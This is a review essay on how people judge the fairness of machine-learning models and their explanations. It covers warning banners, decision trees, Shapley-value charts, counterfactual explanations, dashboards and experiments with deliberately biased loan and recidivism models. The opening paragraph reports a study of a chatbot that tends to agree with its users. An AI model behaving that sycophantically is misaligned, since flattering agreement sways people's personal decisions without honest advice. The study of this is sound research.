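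*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Some saw a banner that disclosed this tendency, and others saw one that also described its effects. The banners lowered opinions of the chatbot a little (d = −0.14 for the quality of its answers under the strongest banner) but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed people.

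One likely reason for the difference is that investors who saw a warning could pick the other model, while people who talked to the chatbot had no alternative. A customer whose bank uses a single model has no alternative either, so a warning on a refusal letter may lower the customer's opinion of the bank without helping them do anything about the decision.

### How a baseline can justify a gap

Readers may also see a gap clearly and judge it fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied how this judgment depends on what people know about the groups. They focused on infra-marginality, the problem that differences between groups can affect a fairness measure even if the model works the same way for everyone.

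Suppose that a model detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy people in both of two groups. If 5% of the first group have cancer, the model is right about 94% of the time. If 40% of the second group have cancer, it is right 89% of the time. The model is less accurate for the second group only because more of its members have the disease, which is harder for this model to judge than health. (The same arithmetic is behind many of the conflicts between fairness measures.)

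The researchers described a cancer prediction system for two groups, Race A and Race B. In a typical question, participants read that a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. They then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

- 88% accuracy for both groups, the level of the better separate model
- 83% for both groups, the average of the two separate models
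- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B, the same as the separate models

Each person answered 28 such questions, which varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each race. When the separate models were equally accurate, people preferred the systems with equal accuracy. When they read nothing about the separate models, they preferred equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, people gave the highest average ratings to the system that kept the gap. There is stronger evidence that they preferred it to the 83% system than to the 88% system.

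That last preference is strange, because a system that is 88% accurate for both groups is better for Race B than one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and no worse for Race A. Participants may have doubted that anyone could build the equally accurate system. They may also, as Tong and colleagues suggest, have used the separate models as a reference point and rated each system by how closely it matched them. In that case, a high rating for the system with the gap would not show that people thought the gap was deserved.

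People also considered why the accuracy gap might exist. When Race A had more training data and higher accuracy, no system was rated significantly fairer than the others. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, people mostly rated the system that kept the gap significantly fairer than the others. They seem to have reasoned that a shortage of data couldn't explain the lower accuracy, so the task must be harder for Race A. The questions didn't support this conclusion, because Race A's records could also have been less accurate or out of date.

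The sample limits how far the result applies. The researchers recruited people who knew some machine learning, mainly through university mailing lists and LinkedIn groups. Of the 380 who started, 186 did not finish, and filters for speed and inconsistent answers removed another 109, which left 85. The consistency filter may have removed people with no settled view of fairness. The researchers also compared the ratings using tests designed for separate groups, although the same people rated all three systems, so the p-values are approximate.

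The study presented all of its information in sentences, so it doesn't compare displays, but it suggests that the choice of baseline matters for dashboards. A hospital that shows only its system's accuracy for each race may prompt readers to ask for equal treatment. If it adds the accuracy of separate models, readers may accept the same accuracy gap as normal. The hospital could use the extra figures to inform people or to excuse a poor model, and readers would have trouble telling which.

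### Simpler and more accurate decision trees

A model may look fairer if its explanation is easier to follow. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, tested this on 1,047 students in Germany, using a system that predicts who will drop out of university. Each student saw one decision tree, a diagram that leads from question to question until it reaches a prediction. The simple tree had two levels of questions and the complex one had up to five. A line below the tree gave its accuracy as either 95% or 65%.

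The researchers measured two aspects of perceived fairness. Informational fairness is how well people think the system explains its decisions, and distributive fairness is how far they think people get what they deserve. The simple tree raised both ratings slightly, by 0.16 and 0.12 standard deviations respectively.

Accuracy made no difference to either. Participants had noticed the figure, since those who saw 95% agreed more strongly that the tree was accurate (about 3.3 on a five-point scale, against 2.8). Yet they thought a tree that was wrong 35 times in 100 was as fair as one that was wrong 5 times. A tree with 65% accuracy may be useless, because if 30% of students drop out, predicting that nobody will is right 70% of the time. The participants were students judging an imaginary system that could not harm them, and they might have cared more about errors in a real one.

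The effect of simplicity is also hard to interpret. One of the questions about informational fairness asked whether the reasons for the prediction were understandable, and a smaller diagram is almost certain to score better on that. The two trees also used different rules, so students who preferred the simple one may have preferred its rules as well as its display. A test of display alone would have to show the same rules in two ways.

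Lünich and Keller put more weight on what they call causability, or how well people feel they understand the cause-and-effect links in a model. Causability was much more strongly associated with informational fairness (0.69) and distributive fairness (0.43) than the design of the tree was. But the researchers asked students about causability rather than varying it, and the questions closely resembled the ones about informational fairness. Students who liked the system could have given high scores on both. The strong link is therefore a correlation between two sets of answers, and it doesn't show that helping people understand a model makes it look fairer.

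The term can also lead readers to confuse what changes a prediction with what causes the outcome, as they can with feature attributions. A student who follows every branch of the tree understands what changes the prediction, but not what makes people drop out.

Adding detail, like removing it, can make a model look fairer. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that irrelevant extra detail made people rate a model that used only race and gender as fairer with respect to race. In either case, a higher fairness rating is not evidence that readers have understood the model.

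### A favourable outcome makes a model look fairer

People who receive an explanation from a bank or an employer have usually just been told of a decision about themselves. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much such a decision affects people's view of the model. They told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks.

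The workers read how the company had built the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In one version, the rates were between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white people but several times that for every other racial group. After correctly answering questions about the description, people guessed whether they would qualify, submitted their worker ID and were told that they had passed or failed. The result was random, and the researchers told them so at the end. The analysis covered 579 people.

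Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Workers who saw unequal error rates across groups rated it 0.40 points less fair than those who saw equal ones. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, so failing lowered them by about 0.7 standard deviations and unequal error rates by less than 0.3. On average, people who passed would rate an algorithm with very unequal error rates as fairer than people who failed would rate one with equal error rates.

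Workers who failed may have given lower fairness ratings partly out of disappointment, but some of the difference may have been reasonable. Of the 579 workers, 426 had expected to pass. Someone who knows their work is good and then fails has learned that the algorithm makes mistakes. The fairness scale included a question about whether the process would make mistakes, so it partly measured accuracy. But this can't explain the whole difference, because workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed.

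On average, it made almost no difference whether the company published details about the algorithm, used machine learning or hand-written rules, or had staff review the decisions. Publishing details did make people react more strongly to unequal error rates, by about half a point. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, describes a similar pattern in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see an uneven distribution and raised it when they helped people see an even one. Openness therefore seems to inform people more than it reassures them, and the information can count for or against a model.

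Customers' fairness ratings can therefore mislead a comparison of displays if the approval rate also changes. Suppose that approved customers rate a bank's model 4.5 on average and refused customers rate it 3.5. If the bank introduces a new explanation screen in the same month as its approval rate rises from 50% to 70%, the average rating will go from 4.0 to 4.2 even if the screen has no effect. The bank should compare ratings before and after the change separately for approved and refused customers.

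Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) held the outcome constant in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan request the bank always refused. Adding an explanation raised perceived informational fairness, and letting Kim contest the decision raised people's opinion of the process. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight of the algorithm made the decision seem fairer.

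This design removes the difference between winners and losers, but it also leaves participants with nothing at stake. The study covers only refusals, and because its explanations were always in text, it can't show whether a chart would have worked as well. A stronger test of a display would be to tell people the outcome of their own application, assign the display at random and analyse approvals and refusals separately.

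### Dashboards that combine several fairness measures

Fairness dashboards give people many numbers to judge, whereas the experiments with inputs, investments and trees gave them at most a few. People may find a gap on a dashboard without understanding the measure behind it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard called FairAware. It described a model that suggests vacancies to candidates, with 10,000 invented candidates and biases the researchers had added deliberately.

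FairAware reports four measures of fairness. The first is demographic parity, which it calls "group balance". The second divides each group's suggestion rate by that of the most favoured group. The third checks whether similar candidates get the same result, and the fourth checks whether a candidate's result would change if, for example, she were a man. The software puts the four on a common scale and combines them into an "overall fairness score", using weights that the user can change with sliders.

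The sliders make the score depend partly on the reader. Suppose a group scores 90 on one measure and 50 on another. With equal weights the overall score is 70, but it rises to 80 if the first measure counts three times as much, even though the model and the four measurements haven't changed. Verheyden and colleagues included weights so that users could express what they care about, but an employer who wanted a good score could choose weights that produce one.

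Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and only time spent on the tasks predicted success. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was low, at 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Those who felt they understood the dashboard tended to already know about fairness measures, but they did not necessarily score better. The home page displays the groups with the worst overall scores, so some participants may have found the right group by reading off the lowest number.

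The dashboard also has a "Causal Analysis" page, which participants used to look for the reason behind a bias. It connects characteristics such as gender, work experience and gaps in employment in a network, where thicker links mean stronger correlations. A user who sees a thick link between gender and work experience could conclude that correcting for experience would remove the bias against women, but a correlation isn't enough to establish that.

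Every participant saw the same dashboard, so the study can't show how often its design led people to such a conclusion. Researchers could measure this by giving half the users the dashboard and the other half the same links in a plain table headed "correlations", then asking everyone which change to the model would remove the bias. They could compute the right answer because they generate the candidates.

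## Formal analysis and practitioner studies of feature attributions read as causes

Readers can mistake feature attributions for causes, and they can make the same mistake with the links on FairAware's "Causal Analysis" page. Shapley values have an exact formula, so researchers can work out which conclusions a bar chart of them supports and compare those with the conclusions people draw.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

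The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to share out a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one person's score and the average score. The contribution of an input can depend on which other inputs are already known, so Shapley's solution is to reveal the inputs in every possible order and take an average:

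1. Start with the average score of all applicants.
2. Choose an order for the inputs and reveal the person's values one at a time. After each one, work out the average score given the values revealed so far.
3. Credit each input with the change in the average at the step that revealed it.
4. Do this for every order, and average the credits for each input.

The formula for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

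Here d is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the values in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected score from revealing input i after them. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. A model with 20 inputs has over a million sets of inputs, so software such as SHAP, the best-known tool for this, usually relies on approximations or shortcuts.

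The Shapley values and the average score always add up to the person's score. A typical chart has one horizontal bar per input, with the longest at the top. Each bar points right if its input raised the score and left if its input lowered it. The chart is a local explanation, meaning it explains one prediction, not the whole model.

### One applicant, two sets of bars

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay as 0.2, plus 0.6 if the applicant owns a home, and ignores income. Half of applicants have a high income, and 80% of them own homes, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all applicants therefore own homes, and the average score is 0.5. A high earner who owns a home scores 0.8, so the bars showing each feature's contribution must add up to 0.3.

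The formula does not specify how to average over the inputs that are still hidden. The conditional version averages over applicants who share the revealed values. The interventional version keeps the revealed values and fills in the hidden ones from all applicants, which breaks any link between the revealed and hidden values.

| Values revealed | Expected score, conditional | Expected score, interventional |
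|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Owns a home | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High income | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The versions differ only when income is revealed alone. The conditional version then averages over high earners, 80% of whom own homes, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

In the conditional version, revealing income first adds 0.18 for income and 0.12 for the home. Revealing the home first adds 0.30 for the home and nothing for income. Averaging the two orders gives +0.21 for the home and +0.09 for income. In the interventional version, the home gets +0.30 and income gets 0 in either order. Both calculations are correct, and a chart of either would look equally authoritative.

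### Three questions about one bar

A reader may want to know what moved the score, what would change the score, or what would change the real outcome. The table gives the answer to each question for a high earner who doesn't own a home and has a score of 0.2.

| Question | Home ownership | Income |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the score away from the average? | −0.30 (interventional) or −0.39 (conditional) | 0 or +0.09 |
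| What would change the score? | Getting a home would add 0.60 | Nothing, as the model ignores it |
| What would change the chance of repaying? | Unknown | Unknown |

The interventional bar is half as long as the score change from getting a home, because it measures the difference from the average applicant, and half of applicants own homes. If 90% did, the bar for an owner would shrink from +0.30 to +0.06, although losing the home would still lower the score by 0.60. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* and find the result sensible, because a common value does little to explain an unusual score. Comparing with the average is reasonable for explaining what moved the score, but it makes bar length a poor guide to what an applicant should change.

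Suppose 80% of applicants who own a home repay their loans and 20% of other applicants do. Owning a home might make people more careful with money, in which case giving a home to someone without one would raise their chance of repaying. Or family wealth, which the lender doesn't record, might lead people both to buy homes and to repay, in which case giving someone a home would not change their chance of repaying. Both situations could produce the same records, the same model and the same attribution bars.

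In the lender's model, the bars at least point in the right direction, since getting a home does raise the score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction can be wrong in more complex models. In its example, a doctor uses software that predicts chronic heart disease. The age bar is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old, so the doctor may conclude that the 43-year-old would get a higher risk score at 53.

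In one of their examples, the age bars rose with age among similar patients, but raising one patient's age and keeping everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The other bars can change with age too, for instance if chest pain during exercise counts for more in older patients. An age chart is guaranteed to match the effect of changing age only if the model is additive, meaning it sums a separate contribution from each input, as the lender's model does.

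An input can also help a model predict well and still have a misleading attribution bar. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), diabetes and a diet high in carbohydrates both raise blood sugar, and a model predicts diabetes from blood sugar and diet. High carbohydrate intake gets a negative bar, as if it protected against diabetes.

Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes, that half of people eat a lot of carbohydrates whether or not they have diabetes, and that blood sugar is high exactly when a person has diabetes, eats a lot of carbohydrates, or both. Among people with high blood sugar, everyone who eats few carbohydrates has diabetes, compared with 10% of those who eat many. The model correctly lowers its estimate of diabetes risk for those who eat many, but eating more carbohydrates would not prevent diabetes.

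One remedy is to train the model only on causes. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), explanations of ordinary models attributed substantial importance to personnel in predicting energy, although personnel had no causal link to it. When the researchers trained the models according to a causal diagram, personnel disappeared from the Shapley chart. But this remedy requires someone to know the right diagram first, and many readers look at such charts because they don't know what causes what.

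### The debate over which version to show

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with the conditional version but calculated the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct definition. They give the example of a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, used on data where both inputs are always equal. The conditional version gives the two inputs bars of the same length, while the interventional version gives the ignored input no credit.

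Their argument covers only causation within the model, where changing an input value changes the output. They make clear that it doesn't cover how the same features affect each other in the world, though the word "interventional" could easily lead a reader to think it does.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an opposing view, that an input the model ignores still has influence if the other inputs carry the same information. This matters for fairness. Suppose the ignored input in the lender's data were sex instead of income, and 80% of men and 20% of women owned homes. Men would then score 0.68 on average and women 0.32. Home ownership would be a proxy feature, an input that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated.

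The interventional chart would show no bar for sex, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats men and women alike. The conditional chart for a woman who owns a home would show −0.09 for sex, and she could wrongly conclude that the model lowered her score because she is a woman, even though a man who owns a home gets the same score of 0.8. An auditor looking for a gap between groups would learn more from each group's average score than from either chart.

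Each version also has technical problems. The conditional version requires estimating how all the inputs relate to each other, which is hard when there are many. The interventional version can combine values that never occur together, such as age 20 and 30 years of work experience, and the model may behave strangely on such cases.

Other versions add a causal diagram of the inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses a model of salaries to explain why the diagram is needed. The interventional version leaves out the effect of education on seniority, while the conditional version treats a degree as evidence about a person's age, although giving someone a degree doesn't change their age.

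The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) counts the effects that one input has through another. For the home-owning high earner, it gives home ownership +0.21 and income +0.09 if high income leads people to buy homes, but +0.30 and 0 if a third factor causes both. The choice of causal diagram therefore changes the bars for the same model and data. The values explain only the model's score, so they don't show what would make people repay.

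*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the two common versions of Shapley values answer different questions, and recommends that papers name the version they use. Naming the version would help specialists but mean nothing to most loan applicants. A sentence such as "compared with the average applicant, owning a home added 0.30 to your score" would probably help applicants more, though none of these studies tested one.

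### Counterfactual explanations and beliefs about the world

Instead of a bar chart, a lender can give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have led to approval. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations of a score also change what people believe about causes in the world.

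In one study, 93 people from the UK and Ireland were asked to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Education and working in the private or public sector plausibly affect pay, an office plant and a smart watch probably don't, and expensive clothes and a penthouse flat are more likely to result from high pay. The other factors were sleep, expensive haircuts and skiing holidays.

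One group considered the factors alone. Another learned that an AI system used them and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A final group also read an explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more. The second question is a good measure of causal belief, because recommending a penthouse for this purpose makes sense only if renting one raises pay.

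People who read the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). They did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). The explanations seem to have made the factors look more like causes without making the correlations look stronger. The effect was small (eta squared = 0.03), and the groups did not differ significantly on education and sector, which people already regarded as causes.

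The p-values are probably too small, because the published effect size is consistent with a test that treated all 837 ratings (93 people each rated nine factors) as independent, as Gaba and colleagues' regression did with choices.

Experiment 2 repeated the study with 271 people and gave half of them a caution. For participants who saw explanations, the caution said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what actually causes higher salaries. It appeared on a separate page and again before the questions. It lowered these participants' recommendation ratings (p = 0.01) to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

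The caution removed what the explanations had added to the recommendation ratings, but not the effect of learning that an AI system used the factors. In the pairwise tests in Tešić and Hahn's appendix, people who read both the explanations and the caution still gave higher ratings than those who had not been told about an AI system (p < 0.001). The prediction alone had raised the ratings in this experiment. (The main text gives p = 0.02 for that increase, but the appendix gives p < 0.001 and lists 0.02 for the comparison between prediction and explanation.)

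The caution also seems to have lowered ratings for nearly all the factors, so it may have made people more sceptical of true causes as well as false ones. Its specific wording and the reminder may explain why it worked better than the general warning that Law and colleagues tested, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Tešić and Hahn used only sentences as explanations, so their study can't show whether a bar chart would have shifted beliefs as much.

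Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" that state what readers can conclude from an explanation as well as what they can't. They describe a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and advised to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she plans to save the money over two years, she may assume that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances. Both assumptions may be false if the lender uses a complex model.

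Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. The researchers leave testing whether the cards reduce misreadings to future work. The cards describe only what would change the model's decision, so an applicant could follow the advice successfully without becoming more likely to repay.

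### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, whose training in machine learning might be expected to protect them from these mistakes. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built these problems into an exercise for 11 others. The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts, and six had charts of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

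In one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age. Missing data is often filled in with the average, but here it made 38-year-olds look unusually well paid. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant mistook the error for a fact about pay, noticing that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income and commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

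The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations and considered the model about as ready to use. About two-thirds of all respondents gave the model a high rating for readiness.

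Some respondents made up causes to fit the charts, much like the readers in Wang and colleagues' study who added details to patterns they accepted. One thought the model was right to treat widowed people as more likely to earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets.

Few respondents could explain what the bars measured. For the charts of single predictions, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% did not understand it at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. For the other two types of chart, 1.9% described it accurately. These figures can't cover all 197 people, because no whole number out of 197 comes to 1.9%. The standard was strict, since repeating the axis title counted as only superficial understanding.

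Every participant saw charts, so the study can't show that the charts made their judgements worse. Most questions were about the model, not the world, so the evidence for causal misreading comes mainly from individual comments. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model, so training seems to help somewhat. Kaur et al. (2024), summarising later studies, report that both practitioners and lay users misuse and over-trust these kinds of tools.

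### Fraud analysts, clinicians and data-protection experts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether people's decisions depend on which version of Shapley values they see. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as card payments and loan applications, marking each case as a risk or not. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers kept the chart's design the same but varied which of eight versions of the values it displayed. For comparison, they showed no explanation in some reviews.

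No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The conditional version multiplied the odds of higher reported confidence by 1.58. If half of the reviewers would have felt strongly confident without an explanation, about 61% would with this one. The interventional version (called "marginal" in the study) multiplied the odds by 1.11, a difference that could be due to chance.

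Confidence that rises without any gain in accuracy is a warning sign of over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. But the accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. With the conditional version, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly have been about 0.7 to 1.4 times the odds without an explanation. If reviewers were right 70% of the time on their own, they would be right 61% to 77% of the time with the conditional version.

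The reviewers did not answer any questions about causes, so the study can't show whether they misread the bars. It shows that a choice invisible on the screen can affect how sure people feel. A company that changed its Shapley software could therefore unintentionally make its analysts more confident.

Clinicians may be especially likely to turn an explanation into advice, because their job is to intervene. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten cardiologists and internists each reviewed three anonymised cases with several kinds of explanation of a heart-risk model, including counterfactual statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The clinicians rated these statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one praised them in a representative comment as "actionable guidance for patient counseling".

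Lowering cholesterol does reduce the risk of heart disease, so this advice points in the right direction. But the 15% is a change in a model's output, not the result of a trial in which patients lowered their cholesterol. The clinicians are not solely to blame for reading it as a treatment effect, because the researchers wrote "would decrease risk" instead of "would decrease the predicted risk".

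Experts who are less used to such charts may be more wary of them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should look like under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Some found the SHAP charts "uninformative" or too difficult, and two thought they might mislead people. But one expert thought customers could use a chart to contest a decision without understanding it, because they would know where to inquire further. That seems right for a customer who wants to check whether the bank recorded her home correctly. The chart is a much weaker basis for deciding what to change before applying again, and neither the experts' comments nor the clinicians' ratings show which of these ways people would use it.

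## Experiments with explanations of a biased model

A customer can use an explanation to contest unfair treatment only if it shows her that the treatment was unfair. To test whether explanations do this, researchers have deliberately built models that discriminate, explained them in different ways and recorded whether readers notice the discrimination. The most informative experiments also include a fair model, because a display that made readers suspicious of every model would make them suspect the discriminatory ones too.

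### Four styles of explanation for a racially biased model

In an early experiment of this kind, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019, *Explaining Models*) trained a simple model on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. In one version, being African-American raised the predicted risk (the weight on race was 0.177). For the other, they adjusted the training data first, which changed the weight to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%.

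In 2018, 160 American workers on Mechanical Turk each judged six predictions from one of the two versions. For each, they rated from 1 to 7 whether the way the software had made the prediction was fair. They saw one of four styles of explanation:

- Influence explanations listed every input with a row of plus or minus signs for its weight in the model.
- Demographic explanations gave, for each of the defendant's characteristics, the percentage of past defendants who shared it and had the predicted outcome.
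- Sensitivity explanations named the changes to the defendant's details, including race, that would have reversed the prediction.
- Case-based explanations gave the share of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome, or described the most similar defendant.

People rated the biased version as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03). Each person saw six predictions, two of which would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. People rated these two as less fair than the other four (p < 0.001). This difference was larger with sensitivity and case-based explanations, which are about one defendant, than with influence and demographic explanations, which describe the whole model. However, the evidence that explanation style mattered is weak (p = 0.07 for all four styles together).

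Readers may have reacted to the model's low confidence as well as to race. Race could reverse a prediction only for defendants close to the model's dividing line, and the biased version was on average 52% confident about them. A case-based explanation would show that barely half of similar defendants had the predicted outcome, and a reader could call the prediction unfair because it is little better than chance.

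About a third of participants thought that using race was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the biased version as less fair. A sensitivity explanation that mentioned race lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who objected to using race. Even an explanation that makes discrimination explicit may therefore not persuade readers who don't consider it a fault.

This result needs replication. Each combination of model and style had only 20 participants, and the pattern was not significant (p = 0.66) until the researchers added participants' attitudes to the analysis. They measured those attitudes after the task, so the explanations could have influenced the attitudes.

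### Six formats for one loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study of 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers trained a model on US census records to recommend loans based on an applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In the data, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. The model widened the gap, recommending loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

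For the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six formats, all taken from popular software:

- A SHAP waterfall plot has one arrow per input. Each arrow starts where the previous one ended, and together they lead from a base score to the applicant's score.
- A SHAP force plot squeezes the same contributions into one horizontal bar, with the inputs that raised the score on one side and those that lowered it on the other.
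- An ELI5 table lists a contribution for each input and shades it green if it raised the score and red if it lowered it.
- A LIME display has bars pointing left or right from a central line, a small chart of the predicted probabilities and a coloured table of the applicant's details.
- Ceteris-paribus (CP) profiles, named after the Latin for "other things equal", are separate small graphs for each input. Each shows how the prediction would change if only that input changed.
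- An Anchors explanation is a rule in words. It gives conditions under which the model nearly always reaches the same answer, with examples of people who do and don't meet them.

The programs calculate contributions in different ways, so the researchers standardised the numbers and the order of the inputs. The study therefore compares display designs, not calculation methods. Everyone saw the same seven scenarios, which covered three men, three women, and a man-woman pair who were identical except for sex but received different recommendations.

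After each scenario, participants answered questions about how the model reached its decision (comprehension), whether it was discriminatory or unfair (perceived bias) and how much they trusted it. The table gives the average totals.

| Format | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
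| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| CP profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four formats that state each input's contribution scored far higher on comprehension than CP profiles and Anchors, partly because of the questions asked. These covered what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. About two-thirds of LIME's score came from the last type, which a reader can answer by copying from a chart of contributions. CP profiles show what would change the model's score, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of CP profiles did not mainly intend them to show which inputs matter most.

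Readers perceived the least bias with CP profiles, which is surprising because that format shows the discrimination most directly. Its graph for sex has one bar for the applicant's prediction as a man and another for the prediction as a woman. But the reader has to find that graph among five and compare the bars, whereas the other charts print a contribution next to the word "sex".

The two SHAP formats show the same numbers, so any difference in readers' responses comes from the drawing. Perceived bias was 2.4 points higher with the force plot. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 7.7, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. With 73 people per format, the difference is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.06).

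### Why better understanding went with less trust

Participants who better understood the biased model trusted it less, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues explain this correlation with a mediation analysis, which divides the relation between two variables into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't.

Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives −0.63 as the association between comprehension and trust through perceived bias. The rest of the association was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would tend to trust the model about six points less, apparently because they perceived more bias.

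The two outcome measures, perceived bias and trust, may be too similar for this analysis to show much. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.8 between them across participants. Two of the four questions about bias asked whether the model used all the inputs it should and no unnecessary ones. A reader who noticed that the model ignored credit history could answer no and score higher on perceived bias without thinking about sex. If both scales mostly record one overall opinion of the model, adjusting for one will leave little for comprehension to explain in the other.

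That opinion depended heavily on self-interest. In each scenario, participants said whether the model would probably give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one. When they believed either, they trusted the model much more (d = 1.26) and perceived much less bias (d = −0.98). These differences are several times larger than those between most of the formats. They resemble the earlier finding that workers who had passed an algorithm's test rated it as fairer than those who had failed did.

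### Three controlled experiments on comprehension, bias and trust

Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments because a mediation analysis of survey answers can't establish causation. In each experiment, two groups of about 75 people saw displays that differed in one respect.

In the explicitness experiment, both groups saw CP profiles, and one group also saw the model's prediction and each input's contribution as printed numbers. In the fairness experiment, both groups saw a new design that combined the parts of the six formats that had worked best. One group's charts explained the biased model, and the other's explained a model trained to recommend loans at nearly equal rates across sexes and age groups. In the perceived-bias experiment, both groups saw explanations of the biased model in that design. One group could also open CP profiles by moving the mouse over an input, and the other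 saw a version without axes, which were left out to simplify the chart.

The table gives each effect as Cohen's d. The brackets contain the p-value that would result if each of the 75 people per group were counted once.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding printed contributions | +0.68 (< 0.001) | +0.22 (0.18) | −0.26 (0.11) |
| Explaining a fair model instead of a biased one | −0.16 (0.33) | −0.33 (0.045) | +0.44 (0.008) |
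| Adding CP profiles instead of simplifying | −0.07 (0.67) | −0.27 (0.10) | +0.20 (0.22) |

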